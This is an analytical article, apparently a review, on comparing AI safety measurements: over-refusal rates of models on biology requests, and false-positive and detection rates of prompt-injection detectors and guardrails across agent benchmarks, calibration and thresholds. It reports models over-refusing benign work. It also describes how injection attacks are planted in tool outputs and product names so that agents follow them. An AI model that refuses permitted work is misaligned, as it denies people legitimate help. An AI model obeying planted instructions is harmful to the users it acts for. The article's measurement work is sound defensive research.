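J is 1 for a model that refuses every risky request and no benign one. It is 0 for a model that refuses both equally often, whether always, never or at random. The researchers calculated J twice, once with the dual-use versions as the risky requests and once with 15 separate prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. The table shows five of the 19 models.

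| Model | Overall refusals | Benign | Dual-use | J (dual-use) | Should-refuse | J (should-refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100.0% | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100.0% | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% | 0.922 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.004 | 1.3% | 0.009 |

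Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models, but it hardly distinguished toxins from ordinary human proteins. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J. At the bottom, Mistral Large 3 has an excellent benign rate because it refuses almost nothing. It refused one of its 75 runs on the should-refuse prompts.

The case against ranking by overall refusal rate is convincing, but J depends on which requests count as risky. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because distinguishing similar research requests is harder than spotting an obvious threat. But the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose. The toxin task, for instance, asks for a protein that binds the toxin, and such a protein might work as an antidote. If helping with some of these requests is acceptable, Gemini 3.1 Pro's low refusal rate on them is not a failure, and its J of 0.922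 is the fairer score. J also gives a percentage point of false positives the same weight as a percentage point of missed threats, which is hard to justify when harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

The benign refusal rate depends on the mix of tasks. Among benign requests about human proteins with no biosecurity flag, Anthropic's four models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 33.9% of requests to design a binding protein and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. A benchmark with more structure prediction and less enzyme design would have produced a much lower rate for the same models, and both versions could fairly be labelled "benign biology". The rate also varied with the wording of the system prompt, from 41.7% to 61.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a 36-prompt subset.

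Weidener and colleagues note that AI companies now compete on over-refusal, claiming lower false-refusal rates for newer models. Testing such a claim requires using the same prompts and the same grader for the old and new models, as their comparison of three Claude Opus versions did. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused about 33% of benign requests and version 4.7 refused 76.6%, while all three refused every dual-use request. If a prompt counts as refused when most of its five runs ended in refusal, version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that 4.6 had refused. The prompts stayed the same, so a harder test can't explain the rise. A change in Anthropic's filters could, since the test covered the whole service and nearly all the Anthropic refusals came with the same policy reason.

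The definition of refusal also needs to stay fixed, but RefusalBench uses two. Its methods section defines the headline rate as direct refusals plus non-responses, while its results use direct plus indirect refusals, such as answering a different question. The choice makes little difference for most models, but it changes GPT-5.4 Mini's rate on dual-use prompts from 31.0% to 42.1%.

### When "benign" cases are harmful

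If a benign set contains harmful items by mistake, correct flags on them count as false positives, and the measured rate is only an apparent false-positive rate. With m for the share of the set that is really harmful, and assuming the detector catches those items at its usual rate:

apparent rate = (1 − m) × FPR + m × TPR

Suppose that 2% of a benign set is actually harmful. A perfect detector would flag those items, so its apparent false-positive rate would be 2%. Detector A has a true false-positive rate of 1% and catches 95% of harmful items, so its apparent rate is 0.98% + 1.90%, or 2.88%. Detector B has a higher true false-positive rate, 1.5%, and catches only 40% of harmful items, but its apparent rate is lower, at 2.27%.

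Label errors matter most when the measured rate is low. The *SingProbe Technical Report* warns that nobody has exhaustively checked its everyday datasets for unsafe content. Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.25% of the general instructions, so if one instruction in 400 were harmful, those flags could all be correct. The same share of mislabeled cases would barely change Haiku 4.5's rate of 45.2% on FalseReject.

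Many doubtful labels reflect disagreement about where harm begins, and a different definition of harm can change a false-positive rate considerably. PHTest has 2,027 prompts labelled benign and 1,149 labelled controversial. Haiku 4.5 refused 5.7% of the benign prompts and 20.1% of the controversial ones. Counting both groups as benign would raise its false-positive rate on PHTest from 5.7% to 10.9%.

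An audit of another safety dataset suggests that labels from a language model need checking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used a set of moral dilemmas in which an earlier model had tagged the risky actions. Two Claude Opus 4.8 reviewers checked all 12,130 tags and rated 42.8% correct, 40.4% borderline and 16.8% wrong. These percentages don't transfer directly to benign labels, because the tags marked risk and the reviewers were themselves language models. The paper's ranking of models was the same whether it used all the tags or only those rated correct, but the example of detectors A and B shows that bad labels can change a ranking.

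Checking only the flagged items is often much less work than checking a whole benign set. If a detector flags 20 of 1,000 prompts, a person can read those 20 and remove any that are harmful. A fair comparison requires the same reviewer to read every item that any of the compared detectors flagged, without knowing which detector flagged it. If researchers clean up only their own system's false positives, its rate will fall even though the system hasn't improved.

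### What an average over suites means

Minder and colleagues train small models to adopt a set of values early in training. To show that the resulting safety doesn't come from refusing everything that sounds sensitive, they measure refusals on 962 manually filtered OR-Bench prompts and 214 safe XSTest prompts, and report the average of the two rates.

That average gives each suite equal weight, so one XSTest prompt counts as much as 4.5 OR-Bench prompts. A pooled average would divide all refusals by all 1,176 prompts, giving OR-Bench 82% of the weight. The two methods can rank models differently, as an example with two made-up models shows.

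| | OR-Bench (962) | XSTest (214) | Equal-weight average | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 2% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Model B | 15% | 10% | 12.5% | 14.1% |

Both averages are valid. The equal-weight average is the expected refusal rate for someone who draws half of their prompts from each suite, and the pooled average is the expected rate for someone who draws at random from the two suites combined. No real user does either. The pooled weights depend on how many prompts the benchmark designers happened to write or keep, and the equal weights depend on which suites the researchers chose to include.

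Including a saturated suite lowers a model's average false-positive rate without any change in its behaviour. Haiku 4.5's rates of 1.6% on XSTest and 32.8% on OR-Bench-Hard give an equal-weight average of 17.2% and a pooled average of about 28%. Adding OKTest would lower the equal-weight average to 12.0%. An average can also obscure which test sets produce the false positives. Granite Guardian's average of 0.65% on the everyday queries combines 2.86% on science questions, 0.37% on general instructions and zero on the three other sets. Likewise, two of the models that Minder and colleagues trained could have the same average even if one refused more of OR-Bench and the other refused more of XSTest.

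A company that knows its traffic can weight each kind of benign request by how often it occurs. Suppose a safeguard wrongly stops 0.1% of ordinary requests and 30% of harmless requests that look dangerous, and that 1% of the company's benign traffic looks dangerous. Its overall false-positive rate would be 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 0.4%. About three quarters of the false positives would come from that 1% of requests. Halving the error rate on them would reduce the total to about 0.25%, while eliminating every error on ordinary requests would reduce it only to 0.3%. The company can do this calculation only if the benchmark results include a separate rate for each kind of benign case.

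## What do shared test fixtures make comparable?

Two systems that run on the same fixtures face the same mix of easy and hard cases, so the mix can't explain a difference between their rates. In medicine, the best evidence for comparing diagnostic tests comes from studies that give both tests to the same patients, but *Empirical evidence of the importance of comparative studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (2013) points out that reviews comparing tests often use a different set of studies for each test. According to *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, Takwoingi and colleagues showed that head-to-head studies and separate studies gave different results. Only 31% of the available studies were head-to-head.

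*Meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies in mental health* gives the likely reason. Separate studies differ in their patients and methods, and a reader can't tell whether different results come from those differences or from the tests themselves. Statistical adjustment may not solve this. Takwoingi (2016), in *Meta-analytic approaches for summarising and comparing the accuracy of medical tests*, cites a case study with data on individual patients in which direct and indirect comparisons still disagreed after adjustment for thresholds, patient characteristics and the reference standard (the procedure that decides who really has the disease). Of 106 reviews that accepted any type of study, only 18 acknowledged the limits of indirect comparisons.

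AI researchers have less excuse than medical researchers for comparing rates from separate benchmarks, because running a second detector on stored text costs very little, while giving every patient two tests is expensive and sometimes unpleasant.

### What has to stay fixed

Comparable results require more than the same questions. In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on the same model with the same style of prompt, and each got a different result. According to the post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, they traced the differences to how their software extracted the answers and how much text it let the model write.

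To give every system the same test, researchers have to fix the inputs, the prompts, the format in which text reaches the system, and the version of each component. Tests of agents also need a fixed starting state, because an agent that deletes a file in one run would otherwise change the next run. They also need a fixed harness, the software that builds a model's prompts and runs its tool calls. Where a provider allows it, researchers should also fix the random seed, which makes a model's random choices repeatable.

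Even on shared test cases, a detector's false-positive rate can depend on how the text is formatted and tagged. AgentDojo passes tool outputs to the agent as YAML, which puts a label (a key) before each value. When Liu removed the keys from one set of AgentDojo outputs, the false-positive rate of the detector PIGuard fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its true-positive rate barely changed. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a tag for the text's source. It flagged 4.4% of the benign outputs from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service agents, when the tag was "tool_result" and 85.6% when it was "other". Two teams using different tags could therefore run the same detector on the same text and report false-positive rates that differ by a factor of almost twenty.

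The model version can change without the researcher noticing. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) had to discard 2,000 results for Gemini 3 Pro because an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered the requests. Gringras also couldn't control GPT-5.2's randomness because OpenAI doesn't let users set it.

### Benign cases made by replay

Liu made benign cases by replaying a benchmark's correct tool calls with no attack present. AgentDojo includes these calls for each user task, so the replay needs no language model, and nobody has to judge whether an output is harmless. Replaying 97 AgentDojo tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack produced 339 outputs, and replaying 675 τ-bench tasks produced 1,533.

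Liu created harmful cases by placing an attack wherever an outsider could write in AgentDojo's environment and running the same calls again. An output counted as injected if it differed from its clean version. Three attack templates produced 432 injected outputs and left 585 unchanged.

τ-bench has no built-in attacks. Liu therefore took 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent and appended them to product names, which a seller on a marketplace could plausibly write. This gave 584 injected outputs. The third benchmark, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions, and Liu used 1,200 clean and 2,435 injected inputs from it. Finally, 7,504 passages from software documentation, business emails and educational web pages served as ordinary text.

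In the AgentDojo comparison, the benign outputs are the ones that the attacks left unchanged, so they come from different tool calls than the injected ones. Each template changed 144 of the 339 outputs and left 195 unchanged. PIGuard flags 29.5% of all the clean outputs but only 20.0% of the unchanged ones, which implies that it flags about 42% of the clean versions of the 144 outputs that an attacker could change. At least for PIGuard, the comparison therefore understates the false positive rate on the outputs that most need screening. τ-bench and BIPIA avoid this problem because their benign sets include clean versions of the texts that carry attacks.

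### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

The table shows nine of the fifteen detectors. The false-positive rates use the default threshold. The true-positive rates use the threshold at which the detector flags 1% of the benign cases in the same benchmark.

| Detector | False positives, ordinary text | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | True positives, AgentDojo | True positives, τ-bench | True positives, BIPIA |
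|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
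| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |

False-positive rates on identical benign tool outputs ranged from zero to over 90%. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and the choice of cases can't explain them because the cases were the same.

Liu then used Kendall's τ (unrelated to τ-bench) to test whether a detector's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another. Kendall's τ is the share of detector pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

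The false-positive rankings on the two agent benchmarks agreed fairly well (τ = 0.67). If we ignore ties, five pairs in six were in the same order on both. A team that wants to avoid false alarms on tool outputs can therefore learn something from either benchmark, even though one uses YAML and the other JSON.

The detection rankings agreed much less. Kendall's τ was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, where using one ranking to predict the other is no better than guessing. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Prismor caught 72.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and 15.2% in τ-bench, while Sheltron caught a larger share in τ-bench than in AgentDojo.

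With only fifteen detectors, τ has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so a value of 0.28 doesn't rule out a moderately strong relationship. It is safer to conclude that one benchmark's detection ranking is poor evidence for another's, and that an individual detector's rank can differ greatly between benchmarks.

False positive rates on ordinary text only weakly predict those on tool outputs, and are a much worse guide than rates on another agent benchmark. In Liu's results, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Qualifire Sentinel did the opposite, flagging 18.2% of ordinary text and almost no tool outputs. Liu concludes that rates on ordinary text do not predict those on tool outputs, which is slightly too strong. Kendall's τ, calculated from Liu's published rates, is about 0.34 between ordinary text and AgentDojo,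 and about the same between ordinary text and τ-bench.

### Training on the test

PIGuard does well on BIPIA because its published training data contain 1,116 labelled BIPIA inputs, including full emails, tables and code answers with and without attacks. In 2025, Mozilla.ai compared nine open guardrails on BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects this kind of attack effectively. A reader of that comparison would not have guessed that PIGuard catches 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo at the same false-positive rate.

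Holding back some of the attacks doesn't make a test independent of the training data. BIPIA divides its attack strings into a training half and a test half. Liu's main results use only the test half, and none of those strings appear in PIGuard's training data. PIGuard caught 95.1% of them, compared with 97.9% when Liu used both halves. But the two halves come from the same generator and sit in the same kinds of emails and tables, so PIGuard had still trained on examples much like the test cases.

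Training on an attack's wording apparently helps a detector less than training on the kind of document that contains the attack. PIGuard's training data also include 53 of the 62 InjecAgent instructions, but only as short prompts. When the instructions were placed inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases that used those 53 and 55.8% of the cases that used the other nine. With only nine unseen instructions, this comparison could miss a modest benefit from training on the wording, but it rules out a very large one.

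Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on injections that other researchers had planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched those sources and found none of the test benchmarks' attacks. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs, which fits both cases. But only two of the fifteen detectors have enough public training data to check, and the search can detect only exact copies. Wolf Defender's developers report results on a test set built from AgentDojo's attacks, but its training data are private, so outsiders can't tell whether it was trained on similar material.

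When systems' training data are private, a comparison can include a model too old to have been trained on the benchmark. Liu gave Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, the user's request and a tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something else. The model's training data end in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo's release, yet it caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate. The 95% confidence interval is wide (26.6% to 75.2%) because a few high-scoring benign outputs determine the threshold.

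### Seven benchmarks as one task

Researchers can also convert several benchmarks to a common task. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu took 198 to 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful, and asked every model whether to flag each item. Hu released the exact list of items so that anyone can later compare a new model with those already tested.

The common task shows which kind of mistake each model makes. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 84.8% of benign items and missed 7.7% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 9.8% of benign items but missed 54.1% of harmful ones. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in this way: Qwen2.5-32B judged 86.4% of the items correctly and gpt-4.1-mini 84.7%, but their false-positive rates were 18.6% and 5.7%. Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the main ranking because it had run at different numerical precision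 on different benchmarks, another version difference that a table would normally leave out.

The benchmarks still define harm differently after they are converted to one question. In one, a harmful item is an immoral action, and in another it is a statement about a social group that human raters scored as toxic. Hu keeps the original labels and reports each benchmark separately, which is sensible because the average false-positive rate mixes seven definitions of benign. The mixture doesn't determine the ranking here, since leaving out any one benchmark didn't change the order of the models.

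A shared fixture can also contain a flaw that affects some systems more than others. Hu's prompt always makes "flag" option A and "do not flag" option B. Gringras cites earlier research that found language models favour certain option positions. A model that tends to answer A would appear to over-flag heavily on this test, even if it would moderate reasonably well with a different prompt. Presenting each item with the options in both orders would distinguish a tendency to pick A from a tendency to flag.

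### Matching each harmful case with a benign one

Matching each harmful case with a benign case on the same topic prevents a detector from scoring well by reacting to the topic alone. If a benchmark's harmful cases were mostly about payments and its benign cases mostly about calendars, a detector that flagged the word "transfer" would score well without recognising any attacks.

*ACTBENCH* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 such pairs for agents that do office and software work. The two cases in a pair have the same user request, permissions, starting state and scoring criteria. The harmful case adds one planted text in a place the agent had already read while doing the benign task. A benign case entered the benchmark only if the agent completed the whole task in every construction run without meeting any of the criteria for a successful attack. These cases therefore count as benign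 because they passed a test, whereas Liu's replayed outputs count as benign because nobody attacked the environment.

Yao and colleagues used the pairs to compare five safeguards. The percentages are calculated from their counts.

| Safeguard | What it inspects | Harmful cases flagged | Benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Text | 40 (13.3%) | 31 (10.3%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text | 55 (18.3%) | 21 (7.0%) |
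| AgentDoG | The agent's sequence of actions | 167 (55.7%) | 8 (2.7%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Files and skills | 159 (53.0%) | 33 (11.0%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Files and skills | 270 (90.0%) | 90 (30.0%) |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged the harmful cases only slightly more often than their benign partners, so it was responding mostly to what they had in common. In Liu's tests, the same detector flagged at most 0.6% of benign tool outputs and caught more than half of the injections. The two sets of tests used different inputs and thresholds, and treating either pair of rates as a fixed property of Prompt Guard 2 would give badly wrong estimates of the other.

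The five safeguards faced the same cases but received different inputs, since some read text and others scanned files. A buyer can fairly use the table to compare how many of these attacks each product catches and how many false alarms it raises. The table can't show which product has the better classifier, because a text filter doesn't receive the evidence that a file scanner gets. Yao and colleagues also warn that they measured only whether each safeguard recognised the cases, not what would have happened if it had intervened.

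The pairs also allow separate tests of models and harnesses. Yao and colleagues ran 15 models on the same harness, an open-source agent called OpenClaw. Attacks succeeded in 10.1% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8, the lowest rate, and 94.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the highest. The models did about equally well on the benign tasks, so the safer ones weren't simply failing to do the work. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was run on six harnesses, attack success rates ranged from 73.7% to 94.4%.

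Yao and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness, but their data support this only weakly. They compared harnesses using only the most vulnerable of the 15 models, which already fails 94.4% of the time and can't get much worse in another harness. A model with an attack success rate near 40%, such as GPT-5.5, would have left room for the rate to rise or fall with the harness. The absolute rates are also high partly because the procedure for building the attacks revised each one until it succeeded in every construction run or reached a search limit.

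### How the harness changes the test

Gringras tested harnesses on a larger scale by putting 2,617 questions to six models in four ways. This produced 62,808 responses, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. The questions came from BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a set on sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench.

In the baseline condition, the model received the question directly. One harness let it use simple tools, such as a calculator, before answering. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer, and the first copy could then revise it. The last, called map-reduce, had the model split the question into parts, answer each separately and combine the answers.

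The share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% with tools, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided before collecting any data that a difference of up to two percentage points would count as negligible, and the tool and critic harnesses both stayed within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points compared with direct questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

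Much of that loss came from map-reduce changing the questions. Most items were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split the items up. In 150 recorded runs, 75 of the original inputs included answer options, but at most five inputs at any later working step still did. Gringras then repeated 200 questions with the options restored at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 66% of the loss for three other models but made no difference for Llama 4, which gave 143 safe answers with or without them. So for most of the models, the benchmark had partly compared answers to different questions, although the questions appeared to be the same.

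The overall average also hides large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8, while the average over five models moved by only 0.4. Gringras calculates that the choice of harness explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Opposite effects largely cancel in the harness figure, so its small size doesn't mean the harness can be ignored.

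The wording of the instructions inside a harness also affects scores. Gringras compared several harnesses that made the same number of calls to the model and differed only in their wording. When the wording changed from neutral to an aggressive demand to check for bias, Mistral Large 2's accuracy on a set of BBQ questions fell from 89.3% to 66.7%, while Opus 4.6's fell from 95.0% to 94.0%. Under the aggressive wording, models more often said the answer could not be determined when the passage contained it. On TruthfulQA, an aggressive demand to check for misconceptions improved every model's score.

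Asking for written instead of multiple-choice answers can change which model ranks first. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored highest on multiple choice (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6), but Opus 4.6 scored highest on written answers (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). The format may not be the only cause, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the written ones. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, which describes an earlier version of this study, reports a gap of 16.2 points between the two formats on BBQ, while the revised paper reports 4.8 points.

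Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work with another model. Leaving Opus out reduces the loss due to map-reduce to 5.6 points.

### Saturated and unrealistic fixtures

Shared fixtures can become so easy that they no longer help rank systems, as has happened with XSTest. Four of Liu's fifteen detectors flagged 0.0% of the 1,533 benign τ-bench outputs. In Gringras's written version of BBQ, all five models scored at least 97.5%. Researchers who replace the easy cases with harder ones have to rerun the older systems, because the old rates came from a different test.

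Fixtures can also differ from the work a system will do. Leeflang and Reitsma (2018), in *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*, recommend comparing medical tests in the same patients, against the same reference standard. They add that even such studies can be biased, for example if the patients belong to a group that would not normally receive both tests. A comparison that is fair for those patients may then be wrong for others.

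Liu's fixtures have the same limitation. AgentDojo and τ-bench return tidy records from made-up databases, while real agents also read web pages and long documents. The absolute rates will probably differ in deployment, given how much the YAML keys alone changed PIGuard's rate. Liu also chose where to put the attacks in τ-bench, and hiding them in product reviews instead of product names might have favoured other detectors. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would get more past it. Liu expects only the relative results that held on both agent benchmarks to carry over, such as which detectors flag too many tool outputs.

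Liu recommends that a company test detectors on its own agent's tool outputs and count how many tasks the detectors would block. If the company can script the correct tool calls for a few hundred typical tasks and run them in a clean copy of its systems, the outputs are known to be benign and are already in the right format. Logs from real use are easier to collect and more realistic, but an attacker may already have written to some of the sources the agent read, so a person would have to read the flagged outputs before counting them as false positives.

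## Can detectors be compared at their default thresholds?

Liu reported false-positive rates at the detectors' default threshold of 0.5, but used matched thresholds for the true-positive rates. The switch was necessary because some detectors flag far more harmless text than others at 0.5. PIGuard, for example, flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's benign tool outputs. A detector that flags so much harmless text will usually also catch more attacks than it would at a stricter threshold, so comparing detection rates at 0.5 would favor it.

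### What a score of 0.5 means

A typical detector computes a raw number for each text and uses a logistic function to convert it to a score from 0 to 1, which the software compares with the threshold. The score looks like a probability, so 0.5 seems the natural boundary between "probably harmless" and "probably harmful".

The meaning of a score depends on the detector's training data. If half of the training examples were attacks, a score of 0.9 means, at best, that 90% of such texts would be attacks in an evenly mixed collection. In traffic where one text in a thousand is an attack, the odds that such a text is an attack shrink from 9:1 to about 9:1,000, a probability of about 0.9%. A detector trained on one attack for every ten harmless examples would give the same text a lower score, even if it had learned the same things about attacks.

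Detectors' score scales can differ widely. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-injection detectors, searched for the threshold that gave each of two public detectors the best F1, a score that combines precision with the true-positive rate. The best threshold was 0.002 for ProtectAI's detector and 0.986 for DeBERTa-PI. Retraining can also change the best threshold. When the researchers trained one detector several times from different random starting points, its best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, while the best threshold for a simpler linear model was 0.518 every time.

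The retrained copies may still have behaved alike, because thresholds of 0.01 and 0.904 give almost the same decisions if very few texts score between them. But the difference in thresholds does show that a threshold of 0.5 isn't equivalent across detectors. *PIDS-Bench* avoids comparing threshold-dependent results row by row when the detectors' thresholds were set by different rules.

Researchers use "calibrated" in two senses. A detector's probabilities are calibrated if about 80% of the texts it scores near 0.8 are harmful, and likewise for other scores. Its operating point is calibrated if the threshold produces the chosen false-positive rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, use the word in the second sense and warn readers not to confuse the two.

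Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, measured the calibration of probabilities for ResponseGuard, a guard that screens an AI assistant's answers. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

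A temperature correction reduced ResponseGuard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. This correction normally divides every raw number by the same positive constant before the logistic function. The division doesn't change any number's sign, so every text stays on the same side of 0.5. The probabilities can therefore become much better calibrated without changing any decision at the default threshold.

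Calibrated probabilities don't guarantee a low false-positive rate either. When ResponseGuard checked answers sentence by sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of the benign ones. This is partly because false positives accumulate over the sentences of an answer, as they do over the tool outputs of a task. Calibration is also measured over harmful and harmless cases together, while the false-positive rate is measured only over harmless ones.

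### Two questions about two detectors

The default threshold is the right one for testing a detector that a company will install without changing its settings, because results from a tuned detector would describe a configuration the company won't run. PIGuard's high rate is therefore a fair description of what such a company would get on those tool outputs.

A researcher may instead want to know which detector better separates harmful cases from benign ones. The researcher then has to set both detectors to the same false-positive rate before comparing them. The example below uses two made-up detectors to show why.

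| | False positives at default | True positives at default | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 4% | 85% | 60% |
| Detector B | 0.5% | 70% | 78% |

Detector A catches more attacks than detector B at their default thresholds, but it also raises eight times as many false alarms. B catches more when both are set to a 1% false positive rate. A's developer chose a more aggressive default, perhaps because its customers mind missed attacks more than interruptions. B's users can make the same choice by changing its threshold.

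Results at default thresholds are sometimes enough to show which of two detectors has more true positives at the same false-positive rate. If one detector has both fewer false positives and more true positives than the other, lowering its threshold until the false-positive rates match can only add detections, so it will still have more true positives. The order could still be different at a much lower false-positive rate.

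Some systems have no threshold to move. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors with general language models that returned only yes or no, so each language model had a single operating point. In such cases, researchers can adjust the other system's threshold instead. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) did this for a system that screens plans for editing genomes. It tested several language models on 100 safe stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign proteins, then compared each model with a scored classifier set to the same number of false positives. A DeepSeek model wrongly flagged 12 of the benign proteins and caught 54 of the stand-ins, counting proteins with no recorded answer as not flagged. With 12 false positives, the classifier caught all 100 stand-ins.

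### Setting a matched threshold

To match detectors, a researcher first chooses a false-positive budget based on how many false alarms the deployment can tolerate. If reviewers can handle 1,000 false alarms per million benign requests, the budget is 0.1%. The researcher then runs each detector on a calibration set, a group of benign cases reserved for choosing the threshold, and sorts the scores. With 1,000 cases and a budget of 1%, each detector's threshold is its tenth-highest score. Keeping that threshold fixed, the researcher runs the detector on new benign cases and on the harmful ones, and reports the true-positive rate together with the realised false-positive rate (the rate on the new benign cases).

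Liu picked each detector's 1% false positive threshold on the same benign cases used for the results, instead of on separate ones. Liu acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because anyone deploying a detector has to choose its threshold in advance. Each detector is guaranteed to stay within the 1% limit on those cases, but some would exceed it on new ones.

Tuning a threshold on the test cases can inflate a detector's score much more when the test is small. GuardNet, which combines three small neural networks, had an F1 of 0.77 at the default threshold on a 50-item test. Neves and colleagues then tried other thresholds on the same items and got an F1 of 0.92 at a threshold of 0.65. On 200 unseen prompts, half of them harmful, GuardNet's best F1 at any threshold was 0.714, and at that threshold it flagged 53% of the benign prompts. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.667.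 Neves and colleagues advise against tuning a threshold on the final test set, and they describe the 50-item test as a feasibility check that can't support claims of statistical significance.

### How precisely can a threshold be set?

Even with separate calibration cases, the threshold depends on which cases happened to be in the set. Suppose that the calibration cases are an independent sample of the benign traffic and that no two scores tie. If the threshold is the kth highest of n benign scores, and the detector flags anything that reaches it, the detector's true false-positive rate follows a known distribution:

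false-positive rate ~ Beta(k, n − k + 1)

For each benign text, some share of all benign traffic scores at least as high. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The false-positive rate is the share for the text at the threshold. It is therefore the kth smallest of n uniform random numbers, which is why it follows this Beta distribution.

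With 200 calibration cases and a 5% budget, the threshold is the 10th highest score, and the true false positive rate follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution. This rate averages 5.0%, but has a 95% chance of falling between 2.4% and 8.4%. Two teams could calibrate the same detector for the same traffic, get true rates of 3% and 7%, and both report a threshold "set for 5%". The table gives the same calculation for other calibration sets.

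| Benign calibration cases | Threshold | Intended rate | True rate, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | Highest score | 1.4% | 0.04% to 5.1% |
| 200 | 2nd highest | 1% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 200 | 10th highest | 5% | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 1% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 50th highest | 1% | 0.7% to 1.3% |

The relative error is roughly 1 ÷ √k, where k is the number of benign cases at or above the threshold. It is about 32% when k is 10 and 14% when k is 50, so a stricter budget needs a larger calibration set for the same relative precision. These percentages apply to the true rate. The rate measured on held-out cases also has sampling error, which a Wilson interval can express.

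*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026), the source of the first row, tested whether text guards detect when someone asks a robot to do an ordinary kitchen task for a harmful reason. One analysis set each guard's threshold so that it flagged one of 71 benign robot instructions. When requests mentioned the harm as a fact without stating it as the goal, the robot completed the task and Qwen3Guard raised no flag in 85% of runs. The 95% interval, which accounted for the choice of benign instructions, was 5% to 98%. With the threshold set to flag two of the 71 instead of one, the 85% fell to 19%. A reader could therefore judge Qwen3Guard nearly useless or fairly good at this task, depending on whether the threshold allowed one false positive or two.

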